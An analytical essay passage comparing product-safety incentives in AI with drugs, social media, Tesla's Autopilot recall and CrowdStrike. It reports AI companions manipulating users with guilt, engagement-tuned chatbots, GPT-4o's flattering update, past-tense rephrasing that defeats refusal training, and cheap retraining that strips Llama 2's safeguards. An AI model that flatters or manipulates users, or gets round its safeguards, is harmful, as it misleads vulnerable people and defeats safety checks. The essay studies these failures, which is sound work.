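AI companies can track people's exposure to their products much more precisely than drug makers can. Merck could not see who took Vioxx on a given day, and it often learned of a heart attack only if somebody reported it. OpenAI can see what a user wrote, when they wrote it, and which model answered, unless the user has deleted the conversation.

But the logs end when the conversation does, so a company cannot tell from them whether a user who goes quiet has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Hospital records show what happened to patients but not what a chatbot told them, so a good study would have to join the two kinds of records. The makers of open-weight models cannot help much, because they receive no logs from copies that people run on their own computers.

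Medicine has ways to give outsiders access to data. Moslemzadeh and colleagues obtained the anonymised records they studied under a licence from Britain's medicines regulator, after a review of their plans. When Merck asked the FDA for a better label, it gave the agency fuller VIGOR data, and the FDA published updated figures in 2001. The journal's editors first learned of the three missing heart attacks from those figures.

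OpenAI defined the categories for its distress figures, searched the logs and chose which totals to publish. More than 170 clinicians rated responses and gave advice, but they were working on OpenAI's project. Outsiders can study conversations that users or their families hand over, or that become public through lawsuits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, but these are hardly typical.

Privacy is a serious objection to opening the logs, because a long, personal conversation with a chatbot is much harder to anonymise than a diagnosis code. As a partial solution, outside researchers could write the analysis, and the company could run it under supervision and release only the totals.

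### Why slow detection rewards cutting corners

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safety shortcut earns a company $100 million a year until someone traces the harm to it, and then costs the company $300 million. The company loses $275 million overall if tracing the harm takes three months, but comes out $200 million ahead if it takes five years.

A company whose product causes harm may not have to pay for all of it, because proving harm to one person is harder than proving it for a population. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the rate of heart attacks and similar events in the APPROVe trial as 1.92 times as high with Vioxx as with a placebo. That means the drug caused 48% of the events among its users (0.92 divided by 1.92), so the average victim was slightly more likely than not to have fallen ill anyway. In a civil court, a plaintiff usually has to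 show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Merck lost the first Vioxx case and a jury awarded $253 million, but 12 of the next 17 juries sided with the company. It then settled most of the remaining claims for $4.85 billion, less than two years of Vioxx sales at their peak. Vioxx still hurt Merck, whose share price almost halved within two months of the withdrawal, but those losses came years after the decisions that led to them.

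A company that may have to pay for harm also has a reason not to look for it. Merck could tell doctors that nobody had proved a danger partly because it had not run the trial that might have proved one. Critics and plaintiffs can quote OpenAI's imperfect figures on user distress, while a competitor that measures nothing avoids that embarrassment. Companies also replace AI models quickly, which makes it more tempting not to look, because they can claim, perhaps truthfully, that the newer model has fixed the problem. If every large AI company had to measure distress in the same way and publish the results for each model, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for measuring it.

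## Growth without a safety check before release: social media and AI companions

Of the industries compared here, social media is the closest to AI, because companies in both release software without outside approval, change it constantly and reach hundreds of millions of people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was surveying its users about their distress years before OpenAI published figures on distress among ChatGPT users. Meta did not have to show anyone the results before changing its apps.

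The main difference is that Instagram's users pay nothing, and Meta instead sells their attention to advertisers. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, filed against Meta in 2023, a user who goes from one hour a day to five can see roughly five times as many advertisements.

### Filters that Snapchat had first

Most of what the public knows about Instagram's decisions comes from Meta documents that state attorneys general obtained and quoted in their lawsuits. The lawyers chose quotations that helped their case, but Meta's executives could respond to some of these quotations under oath at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026.

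Meta's researchers had found that face filters, which alter a person's appearance on camera, were the main reason popular creators stayed on Snapchat. In February 2018, staff showed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a plan to build similar effects into Instagram and give teenagers a reason to open its camera every day. One employee wrote that "a lot of competitive pressure" made the issue hard to navigate, and that beauty filters would do well in any test even if they were unhealthy. That October, Meta commissioned a Duke University psychologist to review the research. The psychologist found that the risks of editing selfies far outweighed the benefits, but Meta still added the filters to Instagram.

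A year later, journalists and mental health experts attacked filters that imitated plastic surgery, and Meta temporarily banned them. Staff consulted outside experts (18, according to Fortune, 2026) and in November 2019 proposed keeping the ban. Andrew Bosworth, who ran Meta's virtual reality work, objected that users would only move to less restrained apps. Another executive, Jon Hegeman, wrote in an email that a blanket ban would make it harder to be "competitive in Asian markets". The email appears in *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a selection from the trial transcript by The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group.

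A decision memo gave Meta's leaders two options. They could keep the ban on the filters, which would protect users' well-being but limit growth, or lift it and stop recommending the filters, which would limit growth less but leave a "notable" risk. Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to lift the ban. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that critics would rightly accuse the company of "putting growth over responsibility".

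Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm, according to a Massachusetts lawsuit described by Silicon Republic. On 1 April 2020, the day before a meeting on the subject, he emailed staff an order to lift the ban, and the meeting never took place. He found the ban paternalistic. Margaret Stewart, the executive who had proposed keeping it, replied that "there won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever". As with *Challenger*, the people who wanted caution had to prove the danger.

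This is better evidence of competitive pressure than exists for the Pinto or the DC-10, because the documents name the competitor and list growth among the reasons for the decision. It is still incomplete. Zuckerberg gave users' freedom as his reason, and Mosseri testified that he was balancing several considerations and that Instagram still prohibited filters that openly promoted surgery. Nobody measured how much the filters harmed Instagram's users.

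Bosworth had a point if teenagers would have used the same filters on Snapchat, because Instagram would then have lost users by banning them and protected few people. But every company can make this argument about its competitors, so none of them acts.

### A competitor to TikTok

Instagram launched Reels, an endless feed of short videos, in 2020. An internal presentation called it "a TikTok competitor" and one of three big bets to attract teenagers. That September, an employee complained that Reels was everything Meta's research had warned about, and a mental health researcher at the company agreed.

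Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told a BBC investigation republished by MyJoyOnline that the company had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. According to Meta research cited in SigmaLive's *Whistleblowers warn of social media algorithm risks*, bullying and harassment were about 75% more common in comments on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram, hate speech was 19% more common, and violent or inciting comments were 7% more common. But Reels shows people videos by strangers, which may attract nastier comments however carefully a company prepares. There is strong evidence that Meta built Reels to compete with TikTok, but the claim that a slower launch would have been safer rests mostly on Motyl's judgment.

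Meta could also have followed a competitor's good example. When another company switched off autoplay for users under 18, a Meta employee called it a huge move and wrote, "Imagine if we turned off infinite scroll for teens," but Instagram kept the feature.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

In April 2019 a Meta vice-president told Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, by email that the average effect of Meta's platforms on well-being was probably "slightly negative". The vice-president asked for money to change the products, and both Meta and Instagram refused within days.

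In May 2020 Instagram's growth staff wrote "Teen Fundamentals", a 97-page presentation drawing on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. They noted that teenagers were unhappy with the time they spent on the app and that their immature brains made it harder to stop. They also warned that some were turning to competitors, and urged colleagues to think about how to give teenagers more novelty. By September, more than 300,000 American teenagers were spending at least five hours a day on Instagram.

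Meta's public figures were much more reassuring. In late 2021 it reported that less than 0.05% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In its own survey that year, 8.4% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen self-harm content in the past week. The Tennessee Attorney General argues that Meta misled the public. Both figures could be accurate, because at 0.05% per view, a teenager who looks at 175 posts a week has an 8.4% chance of seeing at least one such post. The survey also counted posts that upset people without breaking any rule. AI companies can likewise report harmful content as a share of messages or as the share of users affected. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations gave both, which is more useful than either alone.

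The public learned about Meta's research in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the survey's 12 issues, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than hurt. Meta restricted internal access to its research and shared the results of the self-harm survey with a private group of 66 people.

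### The dispute over harm to teenagers

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, partly because they measure different things. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

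The two correlations have quite different implications, though both sound small. Suppose that 20% of girls are heavy users and 15% of all girls are depressed. With a correlation of 0.06, about 19% of heavy users and 14% of other girls would be depressed. With a correlation of 0.20, the figures would be 29% and 11%. As with chatbots, a correlation can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

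Experiments are better at showing cause. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid a random group of adults to stay off either Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election and compared them with people who stayed off for one week. Leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25.

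*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in the mid-2000s to estimate its effect on students' mental health. It found that Facebook worsened their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

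These experiments are consistent with Meta's own 2019 estimate that the average effect was slightly negative. They are much stronger evidence for a small average harm, perhaps larger for young women, than for the claim that social media caused a teenage mental health crisis. Even a small average harm can matter at this scale. If 15% of a group are depressed, a worsening of 0.041 standard deviations for everyone would raise that to about 16%, or 10,000 more people per million. But the experiments tested adults and college students, so the effect on a 13-year-old who uses Instagram for years is still uncertain.

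### From the first warning to a settlement

More than 40 states sued Meta in 2023, two years after Haugen's disclosures. A senior Meta researcher privately called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute", according to MLex (2026). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, blaming Meta and Google for her depression and anxiety (OPB, *The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court*, 2026).

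The states' own trial began on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, and a judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but must pay up to $17.1 billion within ten years. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls this the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. The sum is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts at $201 billion.

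*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) sets out the main terms. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and block their access to cosmetic procedure filters. Meta had already shut down all third-party filters in January 2025, according to Newswav. That was more than six years after the Duke review, and the settlement's binding ban for teenagers came almost eight years after it.

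Meta's settlement over teen social media use leaves infinite scroll in place. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and data, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a former Facebook data scientist who is concerned that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

About $5 billion of the money depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar rules. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops from two hours to one, and the night block expands to 10pm to 7am. Meta writes in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Bosworth used that argument against a ban in 2019, and Meta now uses it to demand rules for everyone. The second hour is a rough measure of how much of teenagers' time Meta will not give up unless its competitors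 do the same, although Meta would also gain from any rule that slowed TikTok.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. She also worries about free expression and privacy, since users had no say in the deal. TikTok has since settled with Alabama on terms that Keller considers weaker than Meta's. It will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too, which gives a state that wants the larger payment a reason to recommend the weaker deal.

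### AI companions and children

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, 72% of teenagers had tried one.

Some developers have openly tuned companions to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how this was done for the companion app Chai. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going, had the chatbot draft several replies, and sent the user the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

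*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In about 40% of cases, the chatbot's reply used guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. One app, designed to support well-being, never did this, so developers can evidently avoid it.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued that October, and Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle in January 2026. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, 13 months after she sued. It acted much faster than Instagram did, but the change also cost it less, since by its own account minors were less than a tenth of its users.

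Meta's chatbots are the clearest link between the two industries. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing employees, that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions and told them he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. That August, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing this mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it announced it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

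The rulebook is worse than the filter decision in one respect, because the people who were supposed to check the product approved the rule. In the filter decision, staff argued for caution and lost. But the reports do not show that a competitor's move led to the rule.

American officials have acted sooner on AI companions than they did on Instagram. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to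 a machine. It also lets injured users sue. Neither the orders nor the law requires a company to test a companion before releasing it.

### Advertising, subscriptions and time spent

Companies that sell general chatbots have weaker reasons to hold people's attention. A business that pays for an AI model to write software wants it to finish quickly. A customer on a flat monthly subscription brings in no extra money by chatting for another hour, and every reply uses computing power the company must pay for. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, rather than by time spent.

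But OpenAI also wants people to keep returning to ChatGPT. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that a newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Instagram was in a similar position in 2019, when making the product safer also seemed to slow growth. Some users had already complained when OpenAI removed a risky trait, GPT-4o's agreeable manner.

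Subscriptions do not guarantee safety either. Many companion apps charge them, and a lonely customer who has grown attached to a chatbot is unlikely to cancel. Companion companies therefore have a strong incentive to encourage dependence however customers pay, and Instagram's failure could readily recur in their products. The incentive is weaker for companies that sell coding assistants, because buyers can see whether the work is done.

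Advertising could make general chatbots more like Instagram. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads in December 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI promised not to show ads to users under 18 and not to optimize for time spent. Meta has also publicly denied prioritizing time spent, according to the Tennessee Attorney General, yet an internal document from November 2016 described the company's overall goal as "total teen time spent".

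## Releasing first and repairing later: Tesla's Autopilot and AI models

Ford had to bring 1.5 million cars into workshops to shield the Pinto's fuel tank. Meta can change Instagram for everyone overnight, and Tesla can update its cars' driving software while they are parked at home. Easy repair should make products safer, because a company can remove a fault soon after finding it, but it also makes releasing a faulty product cheaper.

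### Why cheap repairs encourage early releases

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this trade-off. A software patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for ten million, because extra copies cost almost nothing. A company that expects many customers therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later.

A formula simpler than theirs shows the idea. Suppose a company can either release a product now and repair a fault later, or test for longer and remove the fault first. Its gain from releasing now is

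G = N(m − h − c) − F

N is the number of copies. For each copy, m is the extra profit from selling sooner, h is what the fault costs the company before the repair, and c is the cost of applying the repair. F is the one-off cost of developing the repair. The table uses made-up values of $10 for m, $4 for h and $1 million for F.

| Copies sold | Repair by free update (c = $0) | Repair in a workshop (c = $50) |
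|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | loses $0.94 million | loses $1.44 million |
| 100,000 | loses $0.4 million | loses $5.4 million |
| 2 million | gains $11 million | loses $89 million |

If updates are free, releasing early pays once the company sells more than about 167,000 copies. It never pays when repairs have to be done in a workshop, and the loss grows with the size of the market.

Early release can also be good for customers. If each of 100,000 customers gains $8 from having the product sooner and loses $3 to the fault before the repair arrives, customers gain $500,000 in total, more than the $400,000 the company would lose. A monopolist still waits, because it doesn't collect the customers' gain. In Arora and colleagues' model, a software monopolist likewise releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

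Competition raises m. If a rival would otherwise take some of the sales, releasing early might be worth $15 a copy instead of $10, and the company with 100,000 customers would now gain $100,000 by doing it. In Arora and colleagues' model of two competing firms, the firm with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patching. A race to release can therefore leave customers better off, so an early release is not necessarily reckless.

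Users also help find the bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models the number of bugs found per month as λ(B − D), where B is the total number of bugs, D is the number already found and λ is the detection rate. Before release, λ depends on the company's testers. After release, it grows with the number of users who send error reports. If λ is 0.1, the testers find about 10% of the remaining bugs in a month. If 500,000 users then send reports and each contributes a millionth to the rate, λ becomes 0.5, and users find about 39%.

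### Permanent harm and partial repairs

The formula treats the harm before a repair as a cost like any other, and it assumes that the repair ends the harm. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet program that crashes but wrong for a fault that kills people, because a patch cannot undo a death. The company's decision also depends on h, which covers only what the company pays, so injuries to bystanders, or harm that goes unnoticed for years, may hardly affect the decision.

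The harm that remains after a partial repair can add up to more than customers gained from early release. Suppose the $3 that each customer lost was $1 a month for three months, and that people use the product for five years. If the repair removes only 90% of the harm, each customer loses another 10 cents a month for the remaining 57 months. That brings the total loss to $8.70, more than the $8 they gained from getting the product early. If the repair removes half the harm, the total is $31.50. The company's own gain may not change, so it has little reason to check how much harm remains.

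### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the regulator's review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 crashes were fatal.

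NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency discussed these findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for repair by software update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and demanded more attention when they approached traffic signals and signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Owners could choose a setting that made the car slow down more noticeably when they overrode the steering, so that they would realise they were back in control.

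NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the recalled cars had the update by the first report, in May 2024, and 98.8% had it by January 2026, leaving about 24,000 cars without it.

It is much less clear that the update worked. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the repair was adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, though it listed no injuries in them. Nine cars had hit something ahead, six had crashed on slippery roads, and five had crashed after drivers accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting that made the car slow down more noticeably was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

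Twenty crashes show that the update did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped. To judge whether it did, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove on Autopilot with and without the update, so it asked Tesla for those distances week by week. Late reporting can also make the most recent months look safer than they were. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

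More than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled customers, and the next month Tesla ended Autopilot in the United States, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports that this investigation covers more than 3 million cars and follows nine incidents, one of them fatal, that raised doubts about how well the system works in poor visibility.

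Remote updates can also keep a repair out of public view. During the earlier investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had improved Autopilot's safety by update without filing a recall, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety*. Tesla also excluded two updates from the 2023 recall that were meant to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes, although NHTSA had raised those problems beforehand. A recall requires the company to describe the defect and report how many cars it has repaired, so outsiders have information they can check, though an update without a recall may make a car just as safe.

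Some software repairs are good enough. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature for driving a Tesla remotely after Tesla updated the software to better detect obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the incidents had been infrequent and minor, so even an imperfect repair left little harm.

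Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had less success repairing a more dangerous fault. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Tesla's repair reached about 99% of its affected cars and Waymo's reached all of them, so failure to deliver the software didn't cause either company's problems.

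The records of these investigations are good evidence about the limits of remote repair. They contain nothing about a rival pushing Tesla to release Autopilot with weak controls, so they are poor evidence about competition.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

AI companies can repair the models they host even faster than Tesla can repair its cars, because users don't have to install anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

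OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

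A made-up example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' opinions count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever users' opinions count for more than a third.

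Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery either. The test results were good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

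The withdrawal was quick:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it and started watching how people used it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

People therefore used the flattering version for about three days before the first repair and about five days before it was completely removed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed even in those few days.

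OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected people to barely notice.

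Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is fair to OpenAI's account, which is unusually candid, but an outage ends when the service comes back. Anyone who had quit a job or broken off a friendship that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement still had to live with the consequences after the update was withdrawn.

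The episode also shows a weakness in relying on users to find faults. A crash annoys users and can be reported automatically, but users may give a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the flattery, and training on users' approval had probably helped to create it. OpenAI noticed within days partly because the flattery was so blatant. A slightly subtler version might have lasted for months. OpenAI does not mention a competitor in its account, though a company that wants to keep its customers has an obvious reason to train on what they like.

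### Why a repair can fix one answer and miss the next

A programmer can often find the lines of code behind an ordinary bug and rewrite them. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and developers usually can't pick out the ones responsible for a bad answer. Instead, they retrain the model on examples of the failure, or add a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones.

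Retraining works best on cases that resemble the examples. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave GPT-4o harmful requests that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. It complied with 1% of them when asked directly, and with 88% when the researchers rephrased them as questions about how people used to do these things and tried up to 20 versions of each. The model had learned to refuse requests phrased in a certain way, but had only partly learned to refuse the harmful content itself. Retraining can also spoil behaviour that was fine before, because a model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers.

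Filters can also fail against people who keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company can truthfully report that it stops 99% of attempts even though most attackers who try 100 times succeed. A company that hosts the model can at least notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

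Rolling back to an older version avoids these problems only if the older version is safe. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so the version it restored was better but may still have flattered users.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as with the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But the maker of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people switch, without knowing how many copies of the old one exist or who has them.

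Safeguards inside those copies don't necessarily last, either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues retrained a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to undo its safety training for less than $200. A repaired model that anyone can download could be retrained in the same way.

Tesla owners had little reason to refuse an update that made their cars safer, but a criminal who uses an open-weight model because it helps with break-ins has good reason to keep the old copy. Even if 99% of users installed a repaired version, the remaining 1% might include most of the people the repair was meant to stop. The last good chance to prevent this kind of harm from an open-weight model is before its release.

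Open weights do help with other faults. Outside researchers can study the model without the maker's permission, and a hospital or bank can keep using a version it has tested, unaffected by the kind of overnight change that OpenAI made to GPT-4o.

### When the update causes the damage

In July 2024, a quickly released update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack, and the company frequently updates it to cover new methods of attack. This update made the software check a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, so it tried to read memory that it should not have touched, which caused the crash. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the update through, and the company sent it to customers worldwide without first trying it on a small group.

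CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Sending out the update had taken almost no effort, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand because they could not stay on long enough to download the correction. In the formula above, c was no longer zero. Attackers can strike before testing is finished, so CrowdStrike was in a hurry, as companies are with security patches, even though this update did not repair an earlier fault.

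AI may be adding to that hurry by finding more flaws for organizations to patch. After a string of outages in November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed the one at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch such flaws, according to the Associated Press. The other outages hit companies including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and officials and the companies said they had no evidence of a common cause.

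A rushed patch can also fail without customers noticing. Hurley (2022) describes an incomplete VMware patch that attackers could bypass, and Dell fixes that still left Windows computers open to attack. Customers who install such a patch may believe they are safe and stop taking other precautions.

Releasing an update to a small group first limits the damage from faults that people can see. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers it crashed, it would have broken 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, and it would have known within minutes. But a small trial does little about a fault that people enjoy. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group before releasing it more widely.

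### When fast repair makes people safer

Fast iteration lowers the expected harm when real use reveals faults that more testing would have missed, and the company can fix them before they do much damage. If a coding assistant writes clumsy programs, for example, its users notice and want the problem fixed, and most of them lose no more than an afternoon's work. Another six months of testing would delay a useful product and might still miss the faults that matter to users.

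If a model could help someone carry out a deadly attack, being able to patch it later mainly lowers the company's cost of releasing it. A single successful attack could do irreversible harm, and the attacker won't report the problem to the company. The company may still save a great deal by releasing early and adding a filter after the first scandal. Chatbots that people confide in raise a similar problem, even though their makers can update them quickly, because the harm can be permanent and the user may not complain.

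The Autopilot recall suggests that one way to tell the difference is to check whether anyone measures the harm after a repair as carefully as the company counts the updates it has delivered. Tesla could report exactly how many cars had received the new software. But NHTSA had to ask Tesla how far those cars had driven and how often they had crashed before anyone outside the company could tell whether the software had made them safer.

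## Approval before sale: medicines, aircraft and AI models

American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually steps in only after something has gone wrong, so Tesla could sell Autopilot first and repair it later. But drug companies and aircraft builders face an approval gate, a legal requirement that an authority approve a product before anyone sells it.

Requiring approval before sale has not stopped drug and aircraft companies from racing their rivals. Merck hurried to release Vioxx before Celebrex, Boeing reworked an old airliner into the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and regulators approved both products. But the requirement changes what a company has to do to win, and it shifts some of the time pressure from the company to the regulator.

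### What drug companies have to prove

In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. A law passed the next year required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This check was weak, because a company could start selling if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III*. They did not have to prove that their drugs worked, and hardly anyone supervised their tests on people.

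Even this weak law kept thalidomide off the American market, but only narrowly. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in September 1960, and the FDA gave the application to a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey. Merrell pressed Kelsey and her superiors, but she refused to approve the drug because the evidence was too thin. She was still refusing when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to birth defects.

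Meanwhile, Merrell had sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors as an experiment, which the law allowed. About 20,000 patients took them. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that ten women who had received the drug this way gave birth to deformed babies. The approval process had worked as designed, and the harm came from experimental use that did not require approval.

Congress closed both gaps in 1962. Since then, companies have had to show that a drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. They can no longer sell a drug just because the FDA hasn't objected, and the FDA reviews their plans before they test a drug on people. Applications also became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

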